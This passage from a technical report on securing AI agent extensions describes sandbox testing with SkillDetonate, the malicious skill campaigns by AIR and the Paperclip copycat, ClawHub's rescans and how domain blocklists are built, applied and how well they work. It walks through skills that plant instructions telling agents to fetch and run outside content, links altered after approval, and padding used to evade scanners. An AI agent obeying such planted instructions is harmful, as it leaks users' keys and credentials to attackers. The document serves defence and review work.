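3. Inside a single process, SkillDetonate labels the values themselves. This covers code that encodes a secret and sends it without writing a file.
4. The model sees only the marker, never a secret. If the marker later appears in a command that the model writes, the data must have come from the sensitive file.
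5. SkillDetonate reports the skill if marked data goes to a destination outside a trusted list. It also reports skills that write outside permitted folders or run programs from untrusted sources.

The fourth step covers cases where a model copies a secret from one place to another, which code tracing can't cover. When a skill writes new instructions for the agent while running, SkillDetonate passes them to the same agent session, so the agent carries them out under observation.

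Ji and colleagues removed each of these two features in turn and tested again on synthetic attacks:

| Version | Attacks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.7% | 2.0% |
| Without tracking of marked data | 95.8% | 16.0% |
| Without running instructions that appear during the run | 74.7% | 0.7% |

Tracking the data hardly changes how many attacks SkillDetonate catches, but it helps the tool avoid flagging benign skills that open a sensitive file and also use the network.

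The 96.7% detection rate covers 150 attacks in their original form and in two disguises. On a third disguise, which other researchers designed, detection was 89.3%. The 2% false-positive rate is less certain because it comes from three false alarms in 150 tests, apparently of 50 benign skills in three forms each, and the true rate could be close to 6%. Even at 2%, most alerts from scanning a whole registry would be false, so the tool makes more sense as a second stage.

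SkillDetonate detected 87.3% of the real malicious skills it was tested on. Ji and colleagues began with 703 and kept the 622 whose attacks they could reproduce on a single Linux machine. They argue that leaving out the other 81 makes 87.3% a lower bound, but it probably makes the rate too high, since someone vetting new skills can't set aside those that won't run properly. If SkillDetonate missed all 81, its detection rate would be about 77%.

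Cisco's scanner did better than SkillDetonate on the undisguised real skills, catching 98.6% against 87.6%. But the scanner caught only 10 of the 65 skills in the sample that Etteib and colleagues tested, so its high score may be due more to how the benchmark's makers chose their skills. Still, static analysis remains useful even when the skill is also run.

In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to record. In others, the attacker's server was offline, or the skill needed an account that the sandbox didn't have. A few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit. Ji and colleagues suggest building an agent that carries out every instruction it reads, providing fake online services, and repeating runs with differently worded requests.

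The list of sensitive files also limits what the tool can find. For invoice-totals, the reviewer would have to add the invoices to the list. The conversation isn't a file, so the design as described has no marker to reveal a skill that leaks only what the user typed.

SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. That is a short wait for one extension, but running all 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' collection one after another would take about 174 days.

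### A link that changed after the scan

Both kinds of analysis examine an extension at a single point in time. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a test of what can happen afterwards. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, advertised as a way to design a web page with Google's tool Stitch. The skill contained no malicious code. Its instructions were to install Stitch's software development kit, treat the online documentation as the final authority on how to do so, and not bother the user with the details. The documentation link led to a domain that AIR controlled.

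Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the scanners AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe. AIR then changed the content behind the link to something harmless by design that collected only the user's email address. AIR, which sells protection against such attacks, says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, after it appeared in a popular marketplace and in an Instagram advertisement.

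Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, checked the parts still visible on GitHub, including the file and the request to add it to the marketplace, and found the skill still there in September. He points out that each instruction is what a careful developer would write for a new and fast-changing product. Only the address was wrong, because it was not on Google's own domain, where Google keeps its documentation.

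A sandbox run on the day of approval wouldn't have helped, because the agent would have fetched the page while it was still harmless. Extracting the endpoints would have turned up the address, and a reviewer who asked who controls it could have noticed that it wasn't Google. But the address looks like a documentation link, and reviewers tend to read those last. If the agent must follow a link before it starts work, the inventory should label that link as an instruction.

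AIR's other counts, which also come from the company itself, suggest that many extensions rely on outside pages. SiliconANGLE reports AIR's finding that over 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, took instructions from unverified outside sources. *Partnering with Air*, a post by AIR investor Sequoia Capital, says that 925 live skills depended on dead links, and that AIR registered these and took control of some 134,000 agents. Holzbauer and colleagues found the same weakness on a smaller scale in abandoned GitHub accounts.

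### Skills that were clean when people began installing them

A publisher can also change the extension's own files, as the developer of postmark-mcp did. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a larger case on the skills.sh registry. The attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, an AI tool that comes with its own skills, and published the copy under a similar name.

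| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registered a lookalike domain and copied Paperclip's code |
| 5 July | skills.sh showed the first installs; the skill files were clean copies of the originals |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code to another part of the project; the skill files stayed clean |
| 11 July | The attacker put a setup guide in seven places, telling agents to download and run a program; six skills showed 46,600 installs between them |
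| 30 July | The attacker made the download start automatically when someone installed the project |
| 2 August | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The program searched for up to 127 files on a Mac or Linux machine, including SSH keys, cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools, and sent what it found to the lookalike domain.

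By the time of removal, the skills had over 1.7 million installs in total. The number of victims could be much lower, because the registry counts installs rather than people, and Zenity added up the counts for several related skills, some with close to 300,000 each. If people usually installed the skills together, there may have been closer to 300,000 separate installations. Zenity doesn't know how many users the program stole from.

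The skills stayed malicious for 22 days. In the same month, the attacker published two PyPI packages that stole the same kind of data. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. Zenity found the skills on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in its sandbox for a conference talk.

A new static scan on 11 July could have found the address, which was in plain text in the setup guide and used a domain that was nine days old. The scan would have had to read every file, because the main skill files described ordinary tasks and only referred the agent to the guide.

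A careless sandbox run can miss malicious code like this campaign's. The agent was meant to open the guide only when it needed to install Paperclip, so a test has to include installation. Part of the malicious code ran once per folder, so each run needs a fresh container. That code also deleted its download after a minute, so the reviewer should record file changes as they happen, since comparing the disk before and after could miss the downloaded program.

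### Keeping an approval up to date

Trail of Bits advises organisations to pin versions, control who can add or update extensions, and use a curated collection instead of a public marketplace. Pinning means installing one exact version, identified by a Git commit ID or a hash of the files. A version label is weaker because a repository's owner can often move it to different code. The pin should also cover dependencies. Someone who had pinned the Paperclip copy to its 5 July version would have kept the clean skill files.

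A pin controls what the user installs, but the files can change later on the user's machine. Ji and colleagues propose recording a hash of the whole folder when it is scanned and comparing it before each run. The comparison has to include files added since the scan. Reviewers have a reason to use this check because it will block skills that update themselves, such as the Moltbook skill.

Neither measure would have caught AIR's change, because the skill's own files stayed the same. The reviewer therefore also needs a list of every address from which the agent takes instructions or software. The safest fix is to copy the text into the extension and remove the link. If the publisher won't do that, the reviewer can save a copy of the page and regularly compare it with the live version, though the server can show the agent a different page from the one the reviewer sees. A remote MCP server has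 the same weakness. A user can save its list of tools, with their descriptions and parameters, and look for changes, but can't see what the server does with the data.

| What changes after approval | Example | Pinned version | Hash check before each run | Saved copy of remote content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher releases a bad version | The Paperclip copy, postmark-mcp | Keeps the approved version | Reveals the change | No help |
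| The extension rewrites its own files | Moltbook skill | No help | Reveals the change | Reveals new instructions, if the reviewer saved the page |
| A linked page changes | AIR's test | No help | No help | Usually reveals the change |
| Someone takes over an abandoned account | Skills found by Holzbauer and colleagues | Helps if the pin is a commit ID or hash | Reveals the change | No help |
| A remote server changes its behaviour | Remote MCP server | No help | No help | Reveals changed tool definitions only |

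Pinning also holds back security fixes, so updates still need a review. The quickest way to review an update is to compare the new version's endpoints with the old inventory. A new address, a new call that sends data or a new instruction to read a web page should lead to another sandbox run, but a spelling correction need not.

Extensions that haven't changed also need rescanning, because researchers keep identifying new malicious addresses. This is a lot of work for a registry. When Liu and colleagues repeated their collection later in 2026, they found about 1.2 million skills, 12.6 times as many as in January. Running each one through SkillDetonate once would take around six years of machine time. A registry could instead repeat the static scan on every skill and run the sandbox only on new versions and skills with new alerts.

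When a rescan finds a malicious extension, removing its listing protects only future users. Zenity warns that copies may remain on users' machines and in other repositories, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users have to delete them by hand. A registry can warn those users only if it has recorded who installed each extension, not just the total number of installs.

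## Building and applying a maintained domain blocklist

A domain blocklist is a maintained list of domains that someone has judged malicious, and it is the usual way to act on the new malicious addresses that researchers keep identifying. Software that applies the list blocks traffic to those domains and allows everything else. A reviewer can also compare the list with the endpoints in an extension's files before the extension has sent anything.

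### What an entry contains

If a sandbox run shows invoice-totals sending the fake `INVOICE_TOKEN` to `stats.example.net`, and registration records tie that domain to the skill's publisher, the reviewer could write the entry below. Most of its fields come from the *ThreatFox Community API* documentation. ThreatFox is a public database of addresses and file hashes linked to malware, run by the Swiss company abuse.ch.

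| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator and type | `stats.example.net`, domain | Separates domains from URLs and IP addresses |
| Reason | Receives stolen credentials | Tells users why the software blocked a request |
| Malware or campaign | invoice-totals | Groups addresses used by the same attacker |
| Confidence | 90 out of 100 | Lets users ignore weak entries; ThreatFox's default is 50 |
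| First seen | 1 October 2026 | Dates the first observation, though the theft may have begun earlier |
| Last seen | 6 October 2026 | Helps decide when to remove the entry |
| Reporter and reference | Reviewer's name; sandbox record | Lets someone else check the evidence |
| Hacked site | No | Shows whether the domain has an innocent owner |

A hacked site becomes harmless once its owner cleans it, so its blocklist entry needs to be narrower and reviewed sooner than one for a domain the attacker bought. The last-seen date is useful but unreliable, and it is empty in all of ThreatFox's sample records.

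### How entries arrive and leave

A person reviews each submission to ThreatFox unless it comes from a trusted reporter, whose entries go straight into the live database. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, abuse.ch asks submitters to send addresses no more than ten days old and to assign high confidence only to those they have checked by hand. Spamhaus, which publishes lists used mainly to filter email, relies more on automation for its Domain Blocklist (DBL). It runs automatic rules over a large share of the world's email and lists a domain when it meets several criteria, most of them secret.

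Blocklist entries need review because attackers plant false ones. abuse.ch describes fake malware samples that contain the addresses of legitimate sites and are made to poison blocklists or blackmail the sites' owners. Automated tools extract the addresses and submit them. One warning sign is that none of the servers in the sample is active. Another is an ordinary web port in malware that doesn't use web protocols, but this doesn't help with extensions, which normally use them. Someone could also plant a false entry with a skill that appears to send keys to a competitor's site, so a reviewer should find out who controls an address before listing it.

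Malicious extensions also contact legitimate services. The weather skill that stole `.env` files got its forecasts from a real weather service, so a reviewer who added every address in the skill to the blocklist would block that service too.

Entries have to expire because addresses change hands. Since May 2025, ThreatFox has dropped entries older than six months from its lookups and downloads. abuse.ch's *Export IOCs* explains that cloud addresses pass quickly from one customer to another. The DNS-filter version of URLhaus, abuse.ch's list of URLs that serve malware, is much stricter and includes a domain only while its URL is still serving malware, or for 48 hours after someone adds it.

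Spamhaus removes a wrongly listed domain from its Domain Blocklist (DBL) for free when it approves the owner's request. Removal usually takes minutes, but some users' local copies of the list lag by up to a day. Other listings end automatically when the domain stops meeting the criteria, and Spamhaus can list it again if the behaviour returns.

### What the public lists cover

| List | Scope | Updates | Terms |
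|---|---|---|---|
| URLhaus | URLs that directly serve malware; no phishing, adware or redirects | Every 5 minutes | Free for non-profit use with an account; commercial use may need a subscription |
| ThreatFox | Domains, URLs, IP addresses and file hashes linked to malware; no spam or phishing | Every 5 minutes | The same |
| Spamhaus DBL | Domains linked to spam, phishing and malware; no IP addresses | Continuous | Free for low-volume, non-commercial use |
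| Google Safe Browsing | Phishing, malware and unwanted software on the web | Google's server sets the interval | Non-commercial only; Web Risk is the commercial version |
| HaGeZi Threat Intelligence Feeds | Malicious domains, some from other projects | Daily for one of its sources | GPL-3.0 open-source licence |

These general-purpose lists each fit extensions imperfectly. abuse.ch's *URLhaus API* limits submissions to addresses that serve a harmful file, so URLhaus could list the server that delivered ClawHavoc's programs but not one that only receives stolen data. ThreatFox accepts control servers, but submitters must name a malware family from a standard catalogue, which is awkward for a three-line script written for one skill. Spamhaus may not notice a domain that appears only inside a skill and never in email.

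Google's *Permitted Use* says Safe Browsing is for addresses a browser would show in its address bar. It could therefore cover a page of fake installation instructions, but an upload address in a script is outside its intended use. Google's *Overview* says locally stored lists have become less effective as threats have grown in number and speed. Google's newer method keeps a list of probably harmless sites and checks everything else with the server.

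HaGeZi is a GitHub project that publishes blocklists for home and office filters. Its guide, *DNS Blocklists*, offers the threat feed in full, medium and mini versions, with a separate list of IP addresses. The forum thread *Quad9 will integrate the HaGeZi Threat Intelligence Feeds (TIF) lists* quotes one HaGeZi list that had 691,626 entries on 1 September 2025. Quad9 is a public DNS service that blocks malicious domains. A user in the thread complained that some feeds Quad9 had recently added sometimes blocked genuine sites. According to *TIF*, HaGeZi contributor xRuffKez collects threatening domains from new registrations, partly automatically and partly by hand.

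Each blocklist's terms limit how it can be combined with others. abuse.ch's *Terms of Use* (2025) forbid derivative works and AI training without consent, so a registry would need consent to merge URLhaus into a list that it redistributes. HaGeZi's licence, recorded in ecosyste.ms' *DNS-Blocklists*, allows redistribution under the same terms. According to Chenard's *Spamhaus blacklist removal*, high-volume or commercial users of the Spamhaus DBL need a separate data service.

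### Lists for agent extensions

As of October 2026, there seems to be no maintained public blocklist devoted to domains used by malicious agent extensions. The nearest equivalents have a wider scope:

- PromptIntel's *MoltThreats* is a skill through which agents report threats and fetch protection feeds. It covers malicious skills, MCP threats and other signs of compromise.
- *Nullcone Threat Intelligence MCP server* describes a database of domains, IP addresses and hashes of malicious skills, alongside ordinary malware.
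- OWASP's *Threat Intelligence*, from a non-profit group that publishes security guidance, points to an open dataset of scan results from the Agent Threat Rules project.

The first two are themselves extensions, so a reviewer has to vet them too. MoltThreats instructs the agent to apply security rules and update a local rules file. If those rules come from the feed, its operator can change the agent's behaviour after installation, as with the Moltbook skill.

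Security companies also publish the addresses they find in investigations, such as the ten Unit 42 listed for ClawHub. Three are host names on ordinary domains, one is a customer's subdomain at a hosting company, three are IP addresses, and three are pages on shared sites such as GitHub. A domain blocklist could cover only the first four, because it can't hold IP addresses and blocking the shared pages would mean blocking the entire sites. A blocklist for extensions therefore has to include IP addresses and full URLs as well as domains. Its maintainers also have to keep revising it, since published reports don't change when attackers move to new addresses.

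### Matching an endpoint to an entry

An exact-host rule matches one host name. A suffix rule matches a name and all its subdomains, and a full-URL rule also compares the path. Suffix rules must compare whole labels, as Google's *SafeBrowsing Design* specifies. An entry for `shop.example` should match `pay.shop.example` but not `workshop.example`, even though it ends in the same letters.

Google Safe Browsing checks several forms of each URL against its blocklists. According to Google's *URLs and Hashing*, the software normalises the URL, drops the port, and combines up to five versions of the host with up to six versions of the path. For `https://files.example.com/v1/upload?id=7`, the hosts are `files.example.com` and `example.com`, and the paths are `/v1/upload?id=7`, `/v1/upload`, `/v1/` and `/`, which makes eight combinations. A match on any of them counts, so Google can list a single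 page on a shared site or an attacker's entire domain.

The kind of rule greatly affects which requests are blocked. Suppose a reviewer has confirmed two malicious URLs. One is `https://stats.example.net/v1/usage`, on the attacker's own domain. The other is `https://drop1.hosting.example/in`, at a company that gives each customer a subdomain. The table shows how four kinds of rule, each made from those two URLs, would handle six requests.

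| Request | Full URL | Exact host | Last two labels and everything below | Registrable domain and everything below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `stats.example.net/v1/usage` (confirmed) | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| `stats.example.net/v2/usage` (new path) | Allow | Block | Block | Block |
| `metrics.example.net/v1/usage` (new subdomain) | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |
| `drop1.hosting.example/in` (confirmed) | Block | Block | Block | Block |
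| `drop2.hosting.example/in` (attacker's second account) | Allow | Allow | Block | Allow |
| `bakery.hosting.example/menu` (innocent customer) | Allow | Allow | Block | Allow |

Blocking everything under the last two labels catches the attacker's new subdomain and second hosting account, but it also blocks the bakery. The last column avoids this on the assumption that the Public Suffix List includes `hosting.example`, which makes each customer's subdomain a separate registrable domain. If the hosting company hasn't added itself to that list, the last two columns are the same and the bakery is blocked.

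The registrable domain is a sensible default for a blocklist entry when an attacker bought the domain. On shared hosts, the entry should name one customer's host or one URL. Similarly, a normal Spamhaus DBL entry covers all subdomains, but for a hacked legitimate site Spamhaus lists only the affected host name and returns a different code, so users can treat the two cases differently.

### Where to apply the list

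A registry can check the files in a submission against the blocklist, and an installer can repeat the check when the user installs the extension. Once the extension runs, a DNS resolver, a web proxy or the agent program can check its requests against the list.

| Place | What it can check | What it misses | If the lookup fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry scan | Every file submitted, on behalf of all users | Addresses that appear only at runtime; many dependencies | Hold the submission |
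| Installation | The exact files and dependencies this user will get | Addresses that appear only at runtime | Postpone the installation |
| DNS resolver | Domain lookups by every program that uses it | Bare IP addresses, URL paths, lookups sent elsewhere | Use the last downloaded copy |
| Web proxy | The host, plus the path and contents if it decrypts traffic | Traffic that bypasses the proxy | The operator chooses whether to block or allow |
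| Agent's tool layer | URLs in commands and tool calls, before they run | What a script does after it starts | Ask the user, or block |

A thorough registry scan has to follow dependencies, because installing one skill can run install commands from several package managers, such as npm and pip (*Skills registry threat models*, 2026).

The usual way to apply a blocklist at the DNS resolver is a response policy zone, a set of blocking rules written as ordinary DNS records. The resolver doesn't return the address of a listed domain, whichever program requests it. This makes it one of the few places that can stop a second program, like those that ClawHavoc's skills installed, from contacting a listed domain. The resolver can't tell which extension caused the lookup, and programs can avoid it by using another DNS service. HaGeZi publishes a separate list to block this kind of bypass.

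A proxy that decrypts traffic can apply full-URL rules, which a DNS resolver can't. But URLhaus's rules for network monitoring tools match only the exact URL in an unencrypted GET request, so they suit malware downloads and would miss stolen data sent by POST.

The agent program knows which command or tool call includes an address, and can check the address before any data leaves. phishunt, a feed of phishing sites, offers its lookups to agents as MCP tools and skills. However, the model may not call the tool, especially if a malicious skill has told it to hurry, so a hook that checks every call is safer. *VirusTotal Inside the Agent Loop* (2026) describes an experimental plugin for the Hermes agent that uses this approach, but checks the hashes of files the agent writes instead of domains. By default, the plugin lets the agent continue if VirusTotal is unreachable, and users can switch on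 blocking for files that VirusTotal has already flagged.

Safe Browsing also fails open, meaning that it lets requests through when a check fails. Google's *No Storage Real Time Mode*, which uses no stored list, returns "safe" after any server error. In *Real Time Mode*, an error returns "unsure" and the software checks its stored list instead. That list holds only the first few bytes of each hash, which different URLs can share, so the software has to ask the server to confirm a match. If that request fails, *Local List Mode* returns "safe". During a complete outage, all three modes therefore allow any malicious address that the software hasn't recently looked up.

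Failing open makes sense for a browser, since users wouldn't accept losing web access whenever the lookup service went down. A registry loses little by holding a submission for an hour, so it should fail closed and let nothing pass until the lookup works.

Programs can also mistake an error for a match. The DBL returns a code in the form of an IP address if a domain is listed, and no code if it isn't. Codes beginning 127.0.1 normally mean that the domain is listed, while codes beginning 127.255.255 report problems such as too many queries. The DBL returns 127.0.1.255 for any query about an IP address, because it doesn't handle IP addresses. A program that treats every code as a listing would block harmless domains once it exceeded its quota.

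### ClawHub's daily rescans

ClawHub began screening skills with VirusTotal in February 2026. OpenClaw, the project behind the registry, describes these steps:

1. ClawHub packs the skill into a ZIP file in a consistent way, adds information about the publisher and version history, and computes a hash of the whole file.
2. It looks up the hash at VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has no verdict, ClawHub uploads the ZIP file.
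3. VirusTotal's Code Insight, a language model, reads the package starting with SKILL.md and summarises what it does.
4. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones.
5. It scans all active skills again every day.

The Hacker News (2026) reports the maintainers' warning that the scans are not a "silver bullet" and that well-hidden instructions may get through.

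The daily schedule lets ClawHub act on new information about an old skill, but the steps OpenClaw describes don't include checking the addresses in a skill's files against a blocklist. The ZIP file includes the publisher's details, so the same skill published from another account has a different hash, and a hash lookup wouldn't connect the two copies. Searching for the address they share would.

One skill that Unit 42 examined had a README containing the known ClawHavoc address in encoded form, followed by 22 MB of padding that made the file too large for many scanners. The security company JFrog disclosed the skill in March, yet in mid-May VirusTotal still rated it clean and users could still download it. A scanner that decoded the start of the file and checked it against a blocklist would have found the address. A registry should also hold back any skill with a file that its scanner skipped.

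ClawHub has since added screening by NVIDIA. It could also add a blocklist check to its daily run with little extra work. If it stored each skill's endpoints at the first scan, it would only have to compare them with the addresses added to the list since the day before.

### What blocklists do well

Checking an address against a list takes a fraction of a second, even with hundreds of thousands of entries, while SkillDetonate needs about two and a half minutes per skill. A match is also easier to explain and dispute than a risk score of 65 out of 100, because a reviewer can show the publisher the matching address, the reason it was listed and the evidence.

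Blocklists also stay precise when malicious extensions are rare, provided their entries are domains used only for attacks, since a benign extension has almost no reason to contact one. A hypothetical blocklist that caught only 20% of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, and wrongly matched one benign skill in 100,000, would raise about 31 correct alerts and one false one over the whole collection. Its precision would be about 97%, compared with about 7% for the scanner in the earlier example.

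Most false matches would probably come from security tools and articles that quote a malicious address to warn about it. The labels in the endpoint inventory help identify these matches, because a quoted address is rarely in a request call.

One blocklist entry can expose a whole campaign when an attacker reuses a server, as the ClawHavoc attacker did for months, no matter how many accounts the attacker opens or how the skills describe themselves. Blocking the server forces the attacker to move to a new address. Every skill that still contains the old one stops working until the attacker updates it, and the update gives the registry another chance to review the skill.

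Blocklists can also reveal past thefts. abuse.ch suggests matching its full list of malware URLs against old web proxy logs. For example, Zenity couldn't tell how many users the data-stealing program in the copy of Paperclip had reached, but the program sent its data to a lookalike domain. Once that domain was public, any organisation with DNS logs going back to 11 July could search them for the domain and find the machines to investigate.

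A search of past logs needs old blocklist entries as well as current ones. ThreatFox's downloads omit anything older than six months, so an organisation that keeps logs for a year should also keep dated copies of the list. It should also check the date of each connection, because one made before the attacker acquired the domain, or after someone else took it over, may be innocent.

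## How much domain blocklists catch and what they miss

A blocklist can only match addresses its maintainers already know. No published study seems to have measured how many malicious agent extensions a blocklist would stop. Researchers have tested lists against ordinary malware, phishing sites and network scanning, and those results are the best available guide to how blocklists would perform on extensions.

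### Four measures

Suppose malicious extensions contact 25 attacker-owned domains in one month. List A contains ten of them, list B also contains ten, and four are on both.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of malicious domains that are on the list | 10 of 25, or 40%, for each list |
| Delay | Time from a domain's first malicious use to its listing | First use on 3 May, listing on 12 May: nine days |
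| Overlap | Share of one list's entries that are also on another | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Wrongly listed domains | Share of entries that don't belong on the list | 50 harmless domains among 1,000 entries: 5% |

Coverage means little without delay. A list that adds all 25 domains after the attacks have ended has full coverage and has stopped nothing.

The overlap between two lists shows how much a user gains by combining them. Here the two lists together contain 16 of the 25 domains, or 64%. Overlap also gives a rough estimate of one list's coverage. If both lists draw independently from the same pool of malicious domains, the share of B's entries that are also on A should be close to A's coverage of that pool. In practice, maintainers copy entries from other lists, which raises the overlap, and lists differ in scope, which lowers it.

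### Coverage of malware domains

Kührer, Rossow and Holz (2014), in *Paint it Black*, tested 15 public malware blocklists and four run by antivirus companies. They analysed the sandbox traffic of more than 300,000 malware samples, extracted the domains that 13 malware families contacted for instructions or further downloads, and checked how many of those domains had ever appeared on a list.

Together, the 15 public lists covered about 429 of the 1,689 domains (25%) across the 13 families, and less than 20% of the domains for eight of those families. Nearly half of the 429 belonged to one family, Citadel, which had its own list after Microsoft seized its domains in 2013. Without Citadel, coverage falls to 16%.

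Specialised lists covered their own subject much better. At the time, abuse.ch ran separate trackers for the malware families Palevo, SpyEye and ZeuS, and the public lists covered between 53% and 59% of each family's domains. This supports creating a list devoted to agent extensions, because a general list may have few contributors who look for them.

The antivirus companies' lists together covered at least 70% of the domains in every malware family and about 90% overall, but users could query these lists only one domain at a time. Kührer and colleagues measured delay only for the public lists, so the 90% may include domains that the companies listed long after the attacks.

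A more recent comparison also suggests that public lists miss many malicious addresses. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects reports of such addresses from social media. Over 31 days, only three of the system's 787 comparable domains and URLs were also in URLhaus, and 227 of 4,914 were in PhishTank, a public phishing list. These figures don't measure coverage directly, because some social media reports may be wrong or fall outside the scope of URLhaus, which accepts only addresses that serve malware.

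### Delay

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) compared six phishing lists with the database of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association of banks, internet providers and security companies. It measured how many days after APWG each list added the same domain.

| List | Domains collected | Mean delay behind APWG (days) | Median delay (days) |
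|---|---|---|---|
| phishunt | 66,743 | 676.1 | 930.8 |
| Phishing.Database | 236 | 388.5 | 64.4 |
| OpenPhish | 26,127 | 257.9 | 4.1 |
| Malware-filter | 24,300 | 255.6 | 3.7 |
| PhishTank | 1,695 | 167.7 | 4.4 |
| PhishStats | 57,299 | 141.9 | 2.3 |

The longest delays are probably exaggerated. The researchers had APWG's data from July 2021 but collected the other lists only from 31 May to 31 October 2024, so a domain that phishunt listed in 2021 and still had in June 2024 would appear more than 900 days late. The Phishing.Database figures also come from very few domains. The medians of two to four days for the other four lists are more believable, and their much higher means suggest a minority of very late or very old entries.

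Even APWG took a median of 16.3 days after registration to detect domains that attackers had registered themselves. Attackers may leave a new domain unused for a while, so the delay after first use could be shorter. Lim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 75% of victims reached a phishing site before anyone had detected it.

In 2014, malware lists varied just as widely in how quickly they added domains. The abuse.ch trackers had listed 80% of their eventual matches within a week of the domains first appearing in the sandbox. UrlBlacklist listed over half of its matches more than a month after they first appeared.

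Blocklists could take longer to add a malicious extension's upload domain than a phishing domain. Attackers send phishing links to many people, any of whom can report them, while an upload address may appear only in a script that nobody reads. But a late entry is more useful against an extension than against a phishing page, because the extension stays installed and may keep sending data.

*Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) gives an example from ordinary software packages. Its researchers searched an internet provider's DNS records for domains that malicious packages contacted. In September 2019, machines were still looking up one of these domains nine months after the removal of the Android audio package that used it. DNS records alone can't prove that those machines were infected, but a blocklist entry would have stopped the lookups.

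### Overlap between lists

*Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (Plonka, Palacio and Perouli, 2025) compares three free blocklists from June 2025: a phishing and scam list from LevelBlue's Open Threat Exchange, HaGeZi's Threat Intelligence Feeds, and the Prigent malware list from Université Toulouse Capitole. Only 665 domains were on all three. HaGeZi's list and the Prigent list share 55,451 domains, so the 665 make up at most 1.2% of either.

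They then checked the lists against a week of real DNS traffic from a network that serves hundreds of research and educational institutions. Users had looked up 1.79 million different names. HaGeZi's list matched 2,907 of them, the Prigent list 236 and the LevelBlue list 27. Together the lists would have blocked 3,140 names, and 3,110 of these (99%) matched only one list.

Of the 236 names on the Prigent list, 27 (11%) were also on HaGeZi's. If the lists were independent samples of the same threats, HaGeZi's coverage would be about 11%. This estimate is rough because the two projects define threats differently and Plonka and colleagues didn't check whether the matched names were malicious. They also found one frequently used domain that one maintainer blocks and another deliberately leaves unblocked.

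Combining lists should therefore raise coverage, but it also combines their errors. Anyone merging lists needs to record which list supplied each entry and why that list included it, but Plonka and colleagues found that most lists don't make the reason easy to find.

### Wrongly listed domains

A blocklist entry can be wrong because the domain was never malicious, is no longer malicious, or is merely unwanted, like an advertising tracker. A match on an unwanted domain can look like a serious attack in a log.

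Farnan, Walton and Wright (2021), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Digital Hygiene Using Historical DNS Data*, used a list of more than 300,000 domains, mostly from open-source feeds, to examine the 2018 DNS traffic of six civil society organisations. They concluded that they couldn't call most of the entries malicious without examining each one, and that most were benign. They gave no count of the benign entries, so this isn't an error rate.

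Blocklists can be misleading. One day in September had twice as many supposedly hostile requests as any other day. Farnan and colleagues traced the spike to what appeared to be one person who had spent five hours looking for file-sharing and pornography sites.

Blocklists also contain old entries. In 2014, Kührer and colleagues found that on more than half of the lists they analysed, 40% to 85% of the domains were no longer registered. UrlBlacklist listed by far the most domains at the time, 127,745, but 72% of them were unregistered. A list's size is therefore a poor guide to its quality. Blocking an unregistered domain disrupts nobody's work at the moment, but someone innocent could register it later and be blocked.

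### Domains that are too new

An attacker can register a domain under some top-level domains for as little as a dollar, according to Lim and colleagues. A blocklist can't include the domain until someone notices it. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) covers 1.52 million domains that security companies had flagged on VirusTotal. The domains it classes as created by attackers had a median age of 60 days when first flagged, and one in ten was older than 403 days.

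A domain-age rule partly fills this gap by blocking, or holding for review, any recently registered domain, for example one registered within the last 30 days. A 30-day rule would have worked well against the copy of Paperclip on skills.sh, whose lookalike domain was nine days old when the skills turned malicious. It would have covered the domain until 1 August, the day before the registry removed the skills.

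However, an attacker can register a domain and wait. More than half of the domains in the 2026 study were too old for a 30-day rule to catch when a security company first flagged them, though attackers may have used many of them earlier. The rule also catches new legitimate projects, so it is better suited to ordering a registry's review queue than to rejecting submissions.

A rule based on domain popularity is stricter than a blocklist. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025), a paper on third-party resources on websites, proposes one that uses rankings such as Tranco, a public list of the most visited domains. Throwaway domains rank low or not at all, but so do most small developers' domains.

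Researchers can also use an attacker's known domains to look for the next one. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a system that starts from known malicious domains, uses historical DNS records to find related ones, and examines where they are hosted. Registration records can help too. Lim and colleagues found that attackers had registered 7.9% of the phishing domains in batches, with similar names, at the same time and through the same company. When a reviewer confirms that one domain in a batch is malicious, the others are worth checking.

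### Shared services and bare IP addresses

When an extension sends data through a messaging bot, a text-sharing site or a request-capture site, blocking the domain would also cut off the service's legitimate users. The researchers who searched the internet provider's DNS records had to leave out pastebin.com and google-analytics.com because those services also have legitimate users, so a lookup doesn't indicate infection.

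A URL-level entry can block a single page or bot token on a shared service. It stops working as soon as the attacker opens another account, so the blocklist's maintainers should also report the account to the service.

Domain lists can't include bare IP addresses, which are common in malicious skills. Etteib and colleagues found installers that download an unsigned program from an IP address. One person had submitted several skills that used the same address under different cover stories. ESET describes Mac skills with an encoded command that downloads malware from an IP address. Lusk found twelve fake security scanners that all shared one IP address, so a domain-only list would have missed them.

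Studies of IP blocklists suggest that adding one would still leave large gaps. Deri and Fusco (2023), in *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness*, checked free lists against machines that were scanning networks for weaknesses. The best list contained 50.5% of the scanners seen at an Italian service provider and 14.6% of those seen at a university in northern Europe. Adding two more lists raised these figures only to 50.9% and 14.7%. The lists matched none of the connections that had no issues or only minor ones, and Deri and Fusco conclude that the lists' makers favoured precision over recall.

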